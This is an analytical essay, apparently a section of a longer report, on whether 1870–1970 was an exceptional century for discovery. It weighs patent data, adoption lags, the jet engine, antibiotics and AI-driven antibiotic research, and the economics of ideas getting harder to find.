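Even if 1870–1970 had been a poor period for science, at least two-thirds of twentieth-century technologies would have come from it. The same reasoning would make 1770–1870 the great age of discovery behind nineteenth-century technologies, and 1970–2070 the great age behind those of the twenty-first. To show that 1870–1970 was special, one would have to count discoveries per decade by the same standard inside and outside the period, or show that the discoveries made during it had larger consequences.

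### How long the lags have been

David's figure of almost 40 years for electricity in factories is the best-known estimate of a lag. Frozen food took about as long. Clarence Birdseye invented his freezing method in 1916, but households did not have freezers until the 1950s. The economist John Kay, in *The limits to productivity growth are set only by the limits to human inventiveness* (2016), thinks the wait is getting shorter. He contrasts smartphones, which were first sold in 2007 and had reached 1.5 billion in use by 2016, with electricity and the car. Benjamin Franklin studied electricity in 1752, and Kay dates the car to Richard Trevithick's steam carriage of 1801, but most households had neither until well into the twentieth century.

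Kay counts electricity from an early experiment but the smartphone from a finished product, the iPhone. The next table separates these stages for twelve technologies. Recombinant DNA means genes spliced together from different organisms, and PCR is a method of copying a stretch of DNA millions of times. "Wide use" means use by a large part of the likely users in the leading countries, so those dates are approximate.

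| Technology | Key discovery | First working version | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway with steam locomotives | No single one | 1804 | 1850s |
| Electric telegraph | 1820: a current moves a magnet | 1837 | 1850s |
| Electric power supply | 1831: a moving magnet produces a current | 1882 | 1920s |
| Petrol car | No single one | 1886 | 1920s |
| Radio | 1887: radio waves | 1895 | 1930s |
| Synthetic fertiliser | 1909: a practical way to make ammonia from nitrogen | 1913 | 1950s |
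| Penicillin | 1928: a mould kills bacteria | 1941 | Mid-1940s |
| Jet engine | No single one | 1937 | 1960s |
| Recombinant DNA | 1970: an enzyme that cuts DNA at set points | 1973 | 1980s |
| PCR | 1976: a DNA-copying enzyme that survives heat | 1983 | 1990s |
| Lithium-ion battery | 1976: lithium slips in and out of layered crystals | 1985 | 2000s |
| mRNA vaccine | 2005: altered mRNA provokes less inflammation | 2010s | 2021 |

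Eight of the twelve came into wide use during the twentieth century, and six of those eight (75 per cent) first worked between 1870 and 1970. A steady rate would produce about the same share, though a short list of famous examples is not enough to measure a rate.

The date of a discovery also depends on which step we count from. Electric power falls outside the special century if we count from Faraday's work in 1831. PCR belongs to it if we count from 1956, when Arthur Kornberg's laboratory found the first enzyme that copies DNA, and so do mRNA vaccines if we count from the discovery of mRNA in 1961. Someone who wants to credit the period with a particular technology can usually find a discovery from those years that led to it.

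Electric power, the car, radio and synthetic fertiliser each took about 40 years to get from a first working version to wide use. The four most recent technologies in the table took 20 years or less, but this is weak support for Kay because the table lists only successes. Any technology from the 1980s that needs 60 years to spread is still obscure, so the recent entries are bound to be the fast ones. The table would look much the same if typical lags had not changed.

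### Counting breakthroughs in patents

Patents come closer to providing the count needed here, because they cover almost two centuries. Most are trivial, so a simple total would not help. Citations from later patents can identify the important ones, but the American patent office recorded citations consistently only after 1947. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent, for example, had only ten citations by 2018.

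Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, used the wording of the patents instead. Their data include more than nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010. They first gave each term in a patent a weight, which is high if the patent uses the term often and earlier patents rarely did. Nikola Tesla's motor patent of 1888 was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", so the phrase counts for a lot there. They then compared patents in pairs, with a score from 0 for no shared terms to 1 for the same terms in the same proportions. Finally, they calculated the importance of each patent:

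importance = total similarity to patents filed in the years after it ÷ total similarity to patents filed in the five years before it

Suppose a patent's similarities add up to 20 with earlier patents and 60 with later ones. Its score is 3, because it resembled little that came before and much of what followed. A patent in the middle of a busy field might have totals of 200 and 220. It has much more in common with later patents than the first patent does, but it has almost as much in common with earlier ones, so it scores only 1.1. Kelly and colleagues call the top tenth of patents by score breakthroughs and count the breakthroughs filed each year.

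The method works reasonably well on inventions that historians consider important. It ranks about 250 famous patents above 74 per cent of all patents, on average, but it puts pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth. Patents also omit most discoveries in the strict sense, because nobody can patent a law of nature.

Kelly and colleagues found three waves of breakthrough patents. The first came in the mid- to late nineteenth century, with electricity and transport prominent in the 1880s. The second, in the 1920s and 1930s, was mainly in chemicals and further uses of electricity. The third began after 1980 with computers and communications, and also includes genetics. The first two waves fall largely within the special century, with a lull between them, and the third falls wholly outside it. None of the waves covers 1945–1971, Hanlon's golden quarter, when productivity grew fastest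 according to several estimates.

This pattern makes sense if inventions take decades to bring benefits. *How Much Does Innovation Drive Economic Growth?* (Kellogg Insight, 2019) reports the team's finding that periods with many influential patents came before periods of high productivity growth. The third wave is harder to fit to this pattern, because American output per hour grew by 2.38 per cent a year between 1996 and 2006 but by only 0.93 per cent a year over the next decade. Kelly and colleagues accept that productivity growth has slowed but still consider the recent wave comparable to the earlier ones (Poets&Quants, 2019). Gordon would reply that a breakthrough in software changes less of life than one in electric power. Patent scores can't be used to settle this disagreement, because they measure influence on later patents, not on how people live. The third wave's scores are also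 the most likely to be inflated. Kelly and colleagues warn that a rush to patent in one field, as happened with software, can make its patents look more influential than they are.

A different use of the patent record suggests that many basic technologies were in place before the special century began. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014) tracks the codes that the US patent office uses to label the technologies in each invention. Until about 1870, the number of codes grew at about the same pace as the number of patents. After that, new codes appeared much more slowly, while patents and new combinations of codes kept multiplying. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had a single code, compared with about 12 per cent now. Officials devised the codes to sort documents, so they are a crude measure of new kinds of technology. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea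 that fundamentally new techniques became more common after 1870, and fits better with a century of combining and improving existing ones.

### Sudden jumps in performance

AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, collected 38 historical trends in performance, such as the size of ships, the power of explosives and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It extrapolated each trend and looked for events that put progress far ahead of what the earlier trend predicted. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each clearly produced more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate.

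Four of the ten came before 1870: an Egyptian pyramid, the enormous steamship *Great Eastern* and the first two transatlantic telegraph cables. Five came during the special century: the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons and the intercontinental missile. Only one came later, in 1987: a material that carries current without resistance at a far higher temperature than any before it.

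The count somewhat favours the special century. If we include smaller jumps of at least ten years' progress, seven of the nine clear cases since 1900 had happened by 1960. If jumps were equally likely in any year from 1900 to 2020, there would be about a one in eleven chance that at least seven of the nine fell in the first half. That would be weak evidence even if the researchers had chosen trends at random, but they looked for trends that people suspected contained jumps.

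Jumps are also a poor guide to importance. The Paris Gun threw shells about 25 times as high as any earlier weapon on record but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Atlantic crossing speed jumped in 1919 because steadily improving aircraft finally had enough range to cross the ocean. Penicillin produced no jump in the syphilis trends that AI Impacts examined. American deaths from the disease fell fastest slightly before the drug could have been in wide use, and earlier treatments already worked, though they were much more unpleasant.

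### Which version of the claim survives

William Nordhaus, an economist who later won a Nobel prize, tested Gordon's figures in a review for The New York Review of Books. He joined two other data series and found that TFP growth fell from 1.7 per cent a year in 1890–1970 to 1.0 per cent in 1970–2014. His series rises more smoothly before 1970 and does not confirm the exceptional surge Gordon found during the Depression and the war. Nordhaus still calls the slowdown after 1970 "rock solid".

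He also agrees that official statistics understate progress in the special century in particular. One reason is that price indexes tend to miss the gain when a new product replaces an old one. In Nordhaus's example, lighting a space for 50,000 hours costs about $350 with old-fashioned bulbs and $35 with LEDs, but the usual statistics record no fall in the price of light when LEDs appear. The other reason is that the statistics leave out the value of longer lives. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose results Gordon reports, found that including it roughly triples the growth of American living standards between 1900 and 1950. This strengthens the case for a special century in how people lived, but it doesn't show that the discoveries behind the improvement were equally recent.

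Kay is less convinced that the great period is over. He accepts that advances since 1970 have been narrow so far, but says computers help researchers make the discoveries that other technologies depend on. Gene sequencing and better batteries are early examples. Electricity took a long time to have its main effect, so some discoveries made since 1980 may not have had theirs yet. The slow growth measured up to 2014 doesn't rule this out.

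The claim about living standards has the strongest support. Life in the United States did improve exceptionally fast, and productivity grew fastest in the middle of the twentieth century. The claim that the late nineteenth century was unusually inventive is also fairly secure, because Smil's history and the patent texts both support it. But nobody has shown that discoveries arrived faster throughout 1870–1970 than they have since, and the patent evidence suggests another wave after 1980. Premise 1 of the argument about AI, that these years saw an unusual burst of discovery, is therefore only partly right.

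## Two test cases: the jet engine and antibiotics

We cannot tell from patent counts and productivity figures what delayed an invention. Inventors may have lacked ideas, calculations, materials, experiments, factories or money, and AI would supply ideas and calculations much more readily than the rest. The jet engine and antibiotics are the standard examples from the special century, and historians know enough about their development to check what delayed each step.

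### The jet engine

In a turbojet, a spinning compressor squeezes the incoming air, and fuel burns continuously in the compressed air. The hot gas turns a turbine, a wheel of blades on the same shaft as the compressor, which drives the compressor. The remaining energy shoots the gas out of the back, which pushes the aircraft forward.

All the parts of a jet engine were familiar by 1930. Charles Parsons built a practical steam turbine in 1884, and within 30 years steam turbines drove power stations and ocean liners. John Barber patented a gas turbine in England in 1791. In 1903 the Norwegian engineer Ægidius Elling ran the first gas turbine that produced more power than it consumed, with a surplus of about 11 horsepower. Maxime Guillaume patented a turbojet for aircraft in France in 1921. But gas turbines barely worked, because the compressor takes most of the energy that the turbine delivers.

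The figures below are invented but roughly realistic. A perfect turbine would get 100 units of energy out of the gas, and a perfect compressor would need 50. In the last row the gas is hotter, so a perfect turbine would get 120.

| Efficiency of both parts | Turbine delivers | Compressor takes | Left for the jet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 83.3 | Nothing: the engine cannot run |
| 80% | 80 | 62.5 | 17.5 |
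| 90% | 90 | 55.6 | 34.4 |
| 80%, hotter gas | 96 | 62.5 | 33.5 |

Moderately better parts turn an engine that cannot run into one with energy to spare. Hotter gas can help as much as better parts, if the turbine can withstand the heat.

In 1926 Alan Griffith of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the British government's aviation laboratory, showed that compressors performed badly because the air broke away from their blades, as it does from the wings of a stalling aircraft. Blades shaped like small wings would prevent this. Griffith could work this out largely on paper. He wanted the turbine to drive a propeller and did not pursue a jet. The laboratory tested the theory on a small rig, then let the work lapse until the mid-1930s.

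Frank Whittle, a young Royal Air Force officer, applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930. He had realised that the engine was well suited to flight, because cold air at high altitude takes less work to compress and the aircraft's own speed does part of the compressing. The Air Ministry asked Griffith for an opinion, and he found a mistake in Whittle's calculations and thought his assumptions optimistic. The ministry declined to pay for an engine because it knew of no material that could bear the heat and stress. The patent lapsed in 1935 because Whittle could not spare the £5 renewal fee and the ministry would not pay it. An investment bank put up the first £2,000 in 1936, and an engine ran in April 1937. About six of the seven years between the patent application and the first run were therefore lost because Whittle lacked money, or a calculation good enough to convince those who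 could provide it.

Hans von Ohain, a physicist in Göttingen, had the same idea independently in 1933 and found a backer sooner. The aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel hired him in the spring of 1936 and paid for the work from the firm's funds. Von Ohain's first demonstration engine ran on hydrogen, which burns so readily that he could put off the problem of burning liquid fuel in a fast stream of air. A Heinkel aircraft made the first turbojet flight on 27 August 1939, three years and four months after von Ohain joined the company. Whittle's engine first flew in May 1941.

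Burning the fuel steadily was Whittle's worst technical problem. The engine had to release heat in a small space many times faster than any industrial burner did, and he had no theory for how to do it. His team tried one arrangement after another until 1940, when a burner from a Shell laboratory largely solved the problem.

The turbine blades also required long tests. They glow while they spin, and hot metal under load slowly stretches. Metallurgists could find out how fast only by loading heated samples and waiting, sometimes for hundreds of hours. In Britain they started with a nickel-chromium alloy long used in electric heaters, added small amounts of titanium and aluminium, and by 1941 had Nimonic 80, which stayed strong at much higher temperatures. German engineers were short of nickel, so they used poorer steel and hollow, air-cooled blades, and their main engine lasted 10 to 25 hours.

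Britain and Germany both had jet fighters in service in 1944. The idea predated the war, but the war ended the shortage of money and factories. The British government, which had balked at spending a few thousand pounds, now paid for whole production lines and gave Whittle's design to the United States.

The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, began carrying passengers in 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in 1954. Investigators put a Comet's cabin in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure to imitate flights. The metal split from fatigue after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. De Havilland had tested a section of cabin through many more cycles without trouble, but it had first subjected that section to an unusually high pressure. This strengthened the metal at the corners, so the test overstated how long the cabin would last. Jet travel became common only after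 the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958.

Jet engines have improved greatly since 1970, though passengers may not notice. New airliners burn roughly 40 per cent less fuel per passenger over the same distance. Much of the saving comes from a large fan at the front that drives most of the air around the hot core of the engine. It is more economical to push a lot of air gently than a little air hard, as a standard formula shows:

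share of the jet's power that moves the aircraft = 2 ÷ (1 + jet speed ÷ flight speed)

If the air leaves the engine at twice the speed of the aircraft, 67 per cent of the power is useful, compared with 87 per cent at 1.3 times the speed. Reliability has improved even more. Until 1985, American rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within an hour of an airport in case one engine failed. The limit for the most reliable types is now more than five hours.

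Cruising speed has not improved, because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. A new Boeing 787 flies at about 900 kilometres an hour, much as the 707 did. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned several times as much fuel per passenger. Better design might reduce that penalty but could not eliminate it. Measured by speed, progress in aviation stopped around 1960, but fuel efficiency has improved steadily since then.

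### Antibiotics

People have so far found antibiotics largely by accident, according to Penn Engineering's *Penn Engineers Create AI Tool to Speed Antibiotic Discovery*, which gives penicillin as the first and most famous example. That is true of penicillin, but the two important antibacterial drugs that reached patients before it came out of deliberate searches, and so did most of those that followed. (Some writers reserve the word "antibiotic" for substances that microbes make, which excludes the two earlier drugs.)

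Salvarsan, a treatment for syphilis, was number 606 among the hundreds of arsenic compounds made in Paul Ehrlich's laboratory in Frankfurt. An assistant had set it aside as useless against another disease. In 1909 Sahachiro Hata, who had learned in Japan how to infect rabbits with syphilis, tested the compounds again on infected rabbits and found that 606 cured them. The drug had by then gone unrecognized for about two years for lack of the right test.

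The sulfonamides went unused for far longer. Gerhard Domagk, of the German company Bayer, had been testing dyes on infected mice for years when he found in 1932 that a red dye, Prontosil, saved them from a deadly streptococcal infection. Tests in dishes would have missed it, because Prontosil does nothing to bacteria outside the body. In 1935 French researchers found that the body splits the dye and releases a simpler molecule, sulfanilamide, which acts on the bacteria. A student in Vienna had made sulfanilamide in 1908. For 27 years, anyone who tested it on infected mice could have discovered a cheap drug against some of the most common fatal infections.

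Luck played a large part in the discovery of penicillin. In September 1928, Alexander Fleming of St Mary's Hospital in London noticed that a stray mould had killed the bacteria around it in a dish. But the drug did not follow for more than a decade. Penicillin broke down easily, and the chemists who tried to purify it gave up. Fleming injected some into healthy animals to see whether it was poisonous, but never into infected ones to see whether it cured them. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) attributes most of this delay to scepticism, misunderstanding and disagreement about penicillin's chemistry and its value to patients. Fleming himself insisted that it suited only infections near the surface.

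Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and Norman Heatley took up the problem again in Oxford in 1939. Heatley found that penicillin moved from the mould's broth into a solvent when he made the broth acidic, and then from the solvent into clean, slightly alkaline water. Fleming could have done this with the equipment he had in 1928. On 25 May 1940 the team injected eight mice with lethal bacteria and gave penicillin to four. By the next morning only the four treated mice were alive.

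Producing enough penicillin for people was much harder. Treating one severe infection took about 2,000 litres of mould broth. In February 1941 the team treated a policeman, Albert Alexander, who began to recover. They extracted penicillin from his urine to reuse it, but ran out after five days, and he died. Korzekwa cites the Oxford apparatus as an example of how feeble the first version of a new technology usually is.

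Florey and Heatley carried the mould to the United States that summer. Government scientists in Peoria, Illinois, fed it corn steep liquor, a by-product of making starch, and grew it in deep, stirred tanks instead of shallow trays. They tried moulds from many places, and the best came from a rotting melon in Peoria. Companies built factories with government help, and American output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 6.8 trillion in 1945, more than three hundredfold. Meanwhile, over a thousand British and American chemists tried to make penicillin without the mould and failed.

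Selman Waksman of Rutgers University had meanwhile made the search for antibiotics systematic. His laboratory grew microbes from soil, mostly actinomycetes, a group of bacteria that live in long threads, and set each beside a disease-causing germ. A clear ring in the dish meant that the soil microbe was producing something that killed the germ. In 1943 Waksman's student Albert Schatz used this method to find streptomycin, the first effective drug against tuberculosis. Pharmaceutical companies copied the method and soon found tetracyclines, erythromycin and vancomycin. Waksman's screen was a true method of invention, because it required testing a great many microbes but no genius and hardly any luck.

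### Why new classes became rare

Chemists group antibiotics into classes by their structure and how they attack bacteria. A new class matters more than another member of an old one, because bacteria that resist one member often resist others in the class. Chesterman and Loy (2026) report in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that twenty classes had been discovered by 1962 but only a handful since, the last "arguably" in 1987. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence in the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* (2026), extends the golden era to the 1980s, but it goes by when drugs entered clinical practice, which happens years after their discovery.

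Regulators have authorised 29 new antibiotics since 2010, according to *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research*, but most of the recent drugs are variations on existing designs. Gepotidacin, which American regulators approved in 2025, is an exception because it attacks familiar bacterial enzymes in a new way. No new chemical class of drugs against *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a common cause of hospital infections, has reached patients in over 50 years, according to *Threat and Control of tet(X)-Mediated Tigecycline-Resistant Acinetobacter sp. Bacteria*.

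One cause is that Waksman's method had already found the compounds that were easy to find. Clements, Fieldhouse and Walker (2026), in *Harnessing artificial intelligence for antimicrobial discovery and optimization*, list the accidental rediscovery of known compounds among the main obstacles to finding new ones in nature. A rough calculation shows the scale of the problem. About one soil actinomycete in 100 makes streptomycin, but only about one in five million makes daptomycin, which reached patients in 2003. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a compound made by one strain in N, a laboratory must test about 3N strains, which is 300 for streptomycin and 15 million for daptomycin. Among those 15 million, the laboratory would find streptomycin about 150,000 times and have to recognise it each time.

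In the 1990s companies tried to replace this kind of search with reasoning. Once biologists could read a bacterium's whole genome, they could pick out a protein the bacterium needs to survive and look for a molecule that blocks it. Between 1995 and 2001 the British company GlaxoSmithKline and its predecessors searched collections of several hundred thousand compounds against 67 such targets. The searches produced five promising leads but no marketed drug. Many molecules blocked their target protein in a test tube, but most could not get through the bacterium's outer defences, or the bacterium pumped them out again. Capable researchers with a sound theory had reasoned about an isolated protein when the difficulty lay in the living cell, and AI could easily make the same mistake.

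New antibiotics also earn poor returns, because doctors rightly hold them in reserve to delay resistance and patients take them for days rather than years. The American company Achaogen won approval for plazomicin in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following April. Large companies have mostly left the field for more profitable ones, according to the Antibiotics-AI Project's *Harnessing AI to discover & design novel antibiotics*. Because poor returns make people search less, we can't tell from a count of new classes alone whether few good antibiotics remain to be found or few people are looking.

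### Antibiotics that AI has found

AI could plausibly help with both the failures of the 1990s and rediscovery. Most of the models learn from tests on whole bacteria, so they predict which molecules will stop bacteria from growing, whatever the target. Researchers can also use a program to discard molecules that resemble known antibiotics.

Halicin, the abandoned diabetes drug that Barzilay's team picked out in 2019, was the first well-known result. The team had trained its model on laboratory tests of 2,335 molecules against the gut bacterium *E. coli*. It found halicin in a library of about 6,000 drugs and drug candidates, then searched more than 107 million other molecules, as Rita Guedes and Jean-Marc Sabatier recount in *Breakthroughs in Medicinal Chemistry*. Eight of the 23 molecules the team tested from the larger search were active. Abaucin followed in 2023. Researchers found it with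 a similar model trained on about 7,500 compounds, according to *Antimicrobial resistance crisis*. It kills *A. baumannii* but leaves most other bacteria alone.

Since then, researchers have moved from searching lists of known molecules to designing new ones. The table shows the main results. "Active" means whatever each team counted as success, so the results in the last column are not strictly comparable.

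| Result | Year | Candidates on the computer | Tested in the laboratory | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halicin | 2020 | About 6,000 | 99 | 51 |
| Abaucin | 2023 | About 6,700 | 240 | 9 |
| NG1, against gonorrhoea | 2025 | 7 million | 2 | 1 |
| DN1, against MRSA | 2025 | 29 million | 22 | 6 |
| Synthecin, against MRSA | 2026 | 46 billion possible | 79 | 13 |
| ApexGO peptides | 2026 | Not comparable | 100 | 86 |

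MRSA is a form of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists many antibiotics. All the named compounds worked in infected mice, as did the two new peptides that the ApexGO team tried.

MIT News' *Using generative AI, researchers design compounds that can kill drug-resistant bacteria* describes how researchers found NG1. They began with about 45 million small chemical fragments and used models to predict which ones might kill the gonorrhoea bacterium. Removing those likely to poison human cells or too similar to existing drugs left about a million, which further experiments and calculations narrowed to one promising fragment. Two programs then built 7 million complete molecules around it. The researchers chose 80 of the best, but chemical suppliers could make only two. One of these was NG1, which interferes with a protein that no earlier antibiotic had targeted.

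Swanson, Liu and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *SyntheMol-RL*. Their program joins building blocks that chemists can buy, using reactions known to work, so its proposals are usually easy to make. It learns which blocks tend to give good molecules. It also favours molecules that dissolve in water, because only two of six potent compounds in the team's earlier work had dissolved well enough for tests in animals. Of the 79 new compounds the team made, 13 were potent, and 7 of those differed clearly from known antibiotics. In the same comparison, the older version of the program produced no potent compounds, and ranking existing molecules produced two. But the team first had to test 10,716 compounds on bacteria to provide the training data.

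Peptides, short chains of amino acids, offer another route, since many living things use them for defence. ApexGO took ten peptides from extinct organisms and proposed ten altered versions of each. NIH's *AI tool could speed antibiotic development* (2026) reports that 86 of the 100 killed at least one kind of bacterium and that 68 per cent did better than the original. The two versions tested in mice matched powerful existing antibiotics. These are impressive laboratory results, but Clements and colleagues point out that such peptides can also harm human cells and may not be stable enough to make good drugs.

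AI can also help after a discovery, as it did with enterololin. This drug kills *E. coli* and its relatives but spares most other gut bacteria, so it may suit people with Crohn's disease. Developers need to know how a drug works before they can take it further. An MIT program took 100 seconds to predict that enterololin blocks a particular protein complex, and researchers then spent nearly six months on experiments that confirmed it. *Researchers discover new antibiotic for IBD* (Dillon, 2025) reports that the whole study took six months and cost $60,000, while such work can take two years and cost about $2 million.

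The next steps have not sped up in the same way. In October 2025 Jon Stokes, whose laboratory found enterololin, hoped to have it ready for human trials within three years. *McMaster researcher awarded more than $2M from Weston Family Foundation* (Dillon, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Stokes had more than $2 million in new funding and expected it to be ready in three to four years. Such delays are ordinary in drug development.

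As of December 2026, no chemical antibiotic that AI discovered or designed appears to have entered a human trial. *Artificial Intelligence in the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* reports that a search of trial registries found no such trial. Almost seven years after its publication, halicin has not got beyond preclinical work, according to *Recent advancements in artificial intelligence applications for the mitigation of antimicrobial resistance*. Zosurabalpin, a drug candidate from a new class that kills *A. baumannii*, came from conventional screening and has gone further than any antibiotic that AI discovered or designed.

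One AI-designed treatment for bacterial infection has reached a patient, but it uses phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, rather than an antibiotic. Doctors in parts of Eastern Europe have used phages for a century. Each kind attacks only certain strains, so doctors must find one to match the infection. In October 2026 the start-up Radical Numerics (2026) announced that a patient had received phages designed by its genome model, Omnii-1. *AI-Designed Phage Treatment of Resistant Bacterial Infection* (Bender, 2026) reports that the infection was *E. coli* that resisted both antibiotics and the available phage treatments. American regulators authorised the treatment for this one person under rules for patients with no good alternative. The phages eliminated the patient's bacteria in the laboratory. *Radical Numerics Says AI-Designed Phages Were Given to One Patient* (EconoTimes,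 2026) reports that the company, citing privacy, has not disclosed whether they helped the patient. There is therefore no evidence yet that the treatment works.

Penicillin went from mice to a first patient in nine months, while halicin has not made that step since 2020. Part of the reason is that fatal mistakes led to stricter safety requirements. In 1937 an American company sold sulfanilamide dissolved in a poisonous liquid, which killed more than a hundred people, and the next year Congress passed a law requiring evidence of safety. Penicillin's first patient, a policeman dying in 1941, also had almost no other treatment to try.

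Cheaper discovery may even make the financial problem worse. Akhila Kosaraju, writing for GARDP (2026), a non-profit partnership that develops antibiotics, estimates that one or two in 10,000 early compounds become drugs, as do about one in ten of the compounds that enter trials. At the lower figure, 10,000 compounds lead to ten trial candidates and one drug. If AI made early compounds ten times as likely to reach trials but changed nothing afterwards, the same 10,000 would lead to 100 trial candidates and ten drugs. Somebody would have to pay for the 90 extra trial programmes, for products that rarely earn back their cost. Kosaraju runs Phare Bio, which is developing NG1 and DN1, so she has good reason to be optimistic about AI, but she accepts that it cannot fix the market alone. AI would help more if it could also predict which candidates will fail in people, but the data for training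 such a model are scarce.

### What cheap reasoning would have changed in 1930

Suppose engineers and doctors in 1930 had unlimited cheap advice from an AI as capable as today's best, but with only the knowledge, instruments and materials of the time.

For the jet engine, the biggest time saving would have been the years Whittle spent without funds. Griffith's objections were about numbers, so an AI adviser could have corrected Whittle's mistake overnight, worked through hundreds of designs and combined Griffith's blades with Whittle's jet. Von Ohain's engine flew three years and four months after he started a salaried job. At that pace, an engine properly backed in 1930 might have flown by about 1934. It would have had to use the steels of the time, but an engine only has to last minutes for a first flight.

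That estimate assumes that good arguments would have persuaded the ministry. Its doubt about materials was reasonable, and only a hot turbine on a test stand could have removed it. Reasoning would also have sped up the later steps much less. An adviser might have suggested adding titanium and aluminium to the heater alloy, but metallurgists would still have had to melt each version and wait while it stretched. Nobody could calculate how fuel burns in fast, turbulent air, so Whittle's team would still have had to try one burner after another. A careful adviser might well have spotted the flaw in de Havilland's cabin test and so saved lives. But airlines also needed factories, long runways and engines that lasted thousands of hours, so reasoning alone would probably have brought mass jet travel forward by only a few years.

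An AI adviser could have helped more with penicillin than with the jet engine. Chain came across Fleming's 1929 paper only in about 1938, but an adviser that read every journal would have had it at once. It could have suggested Heatley's purification and the mouse experiment, which took a day, so most of the eleven years between the paper and the experiment look avoidable. It could also have proposed Waksman's method of screening soil microbes, perhaps its most valuable suggestion. Louis Pasteur had noticed in 1877 that some microbes suppress others, and the method needs little equipment besides dishes. The work with dishes and tanks would still have taken as long, as would the search for a better mould.

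Sulfanilamide is a difficult case for AI. The compound was already available in 1930, but nothing in the chemistry of the day suggested that it could treat infections, and no one had the thousands of test results needed to train a model like the one that found halicin. An AI adviser could only have recommended testing many chemicals on infected mice, which Domagk was already doing.

All these suggestions look better in hindsight than they would have at the time. Korzekwa finds that experts usually disagree about what will work until something does, and in 1930 many doctors thought phages were more promising than moulds. A sensible adviser would have recommended trying both, along with a dozen ideas now forgotten, and somebody would have had to fund every trial.

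Both inventions date from the special century, but they suggest different reasons for its success. The jet engine was an old idea that became possible once turbine engineering and metallurgy had matured, and practical once governments paid for it. If the jet engine is typical, more effort and money can keep progress going, though perhaps at a rising price. Most antibiotics came from a natural stock of compounds that nobody had searched before Waksman, and the early searchers found the common ones. If much of the period's success came from such unsearched stocks, later researchers were bound to find less for the same effort, however able they were.

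## Have discoveries become harder to make?

Researchers looking for antibiotics found the common compounds first, so later searches yielded less. Many economists suspect that something similar has happened to research in general. Rich countries employ far more researchers than they did in 1930, yet their technology improves no faster in percentage terms. That comparison is the main evidence for premise 2 of the argument about AI, that problems grew harder faster than the scientific workforce grew.

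### An equation for new ideas

The idea production function that Agrawal and colleagues use assumes that researchers find more the more is already known. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a more general version, in which past discoveries can either help or hinder:

dA/dt = δ × S^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of knowledge, and dA/dt is the amount researchers add to it each year. S is research effort, measured for example by the number of scientists. δ (delta) stands for everything else that makes research productive, including good instruments and sensible funding.

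λ (lambda) measures crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. They make fewer if they duplicate each other's work. With λ at 0.75, doubling the effort multiplies discoveries by 2^0.75, or about 1.7.

φ (phi) measures the effect of past knowledge. It is positive if old discoveries help people make new ones, as the microscope did. It is negative if the stock of undiscovered ideas resembles a pond that earlier anglers have fished. The version that Agrawal and colleagues use is the special case in which λ and φ both equal 1. It goes back to Paul Romer's work of 1990, and it predicts that ten times as many researchers would make knowledge grow ten times as fast. Nothing like that has happened.

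Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, g:

g = δ × S^λ ÷ A^β, where β = 1 − φ

The larger β (beta) is, the more effort it takes to keep up the same percentage growth as knowledge accumulates. Growth stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If effort grows at a rate of n per cent a year, the top grows at λ × n and the bottom at β × g. Setting these equal gives the steady state:

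g = λ × n ÷ β

Suppose λ is 1, β is 2 and research effort grows by 4 per cent a year. Knowledge then grows by 2 per cent a year. If growth in effort drops to 1 per cent, growth in knowledge gradually falls to 0.5 per cent. If effort stops growing, researchers still make discoveries, but the growth rate of knowledge falls towards zero.

Growth can stay steady even as ideas get harder to find, as long as research effort keeps rising. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* says that people outside academic economics have often misread the research on this point. But research effort cannot grow faster than the population forever unless something other than people does the research.

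### What Bloom and colleagues measured

Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity for the whole American economy by dividing TFP growth by research effort. They calculated effort by dividing research spending, including spending on equipment, by the wages of college-educated men, which gives an equivalent number of researchers. Effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while TFP growth has nearly halved, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of about 41.

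The table gives the average yearly fall in research productivity for the economy and for several narrower fields. Corn has a range because the estimates use both a narrower and a broader definition of seed research.

| What improved | Measure of effort | Fall in research productivity per year | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy (TFP) | Research spending | 5.1% | 14 |
| Transistors per chip | Chip companies' research spending | 6.8% | 10 |
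| Corn yields | Spending on seed research | 6.2–9.9% | 7–11 |
| New drugs approved | Drug companies' research spending | 3.5% | 20 |
| Years of life saved from cancer | Clinical trials | 5.7% | 12 |
| Years of life saved from heart disease | Clinical trials | 7.2% | 10 |

For the medical rows, Bloom and colleagues estimated how many years of life people gained because fewer died of a disease. In the mid-1980s, each published clinical trial on cancer corresponded to more than eight extra years of life per 100,000 people, but by 2006 that had fallen to little more than one. The result depends heavily on the measure of effort, because research productivity hardly fell when they counted every publication on cancer instead of only trials. Cancer research had also become more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, before the decline.

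If λ is 1 and δ never changes, β equals the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the growth rate of the technology. For the whole economy that is 5.1 divided by a little over 1.6, or about 3.1. Each time the level of technology doubles, keeping growth at the same rate then takes 2^3.1, or almost nine, times as much effort. For chips, β is only about 0.2 (6.8 divided by 35), so each doubling requires 15 per cent more effort. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, and 21 increases of 15 per cent compound to the 18-fold rise in effort behind Moore's law. By this measure, ideas got harder to find more slowly in chips than in any other field in the table.

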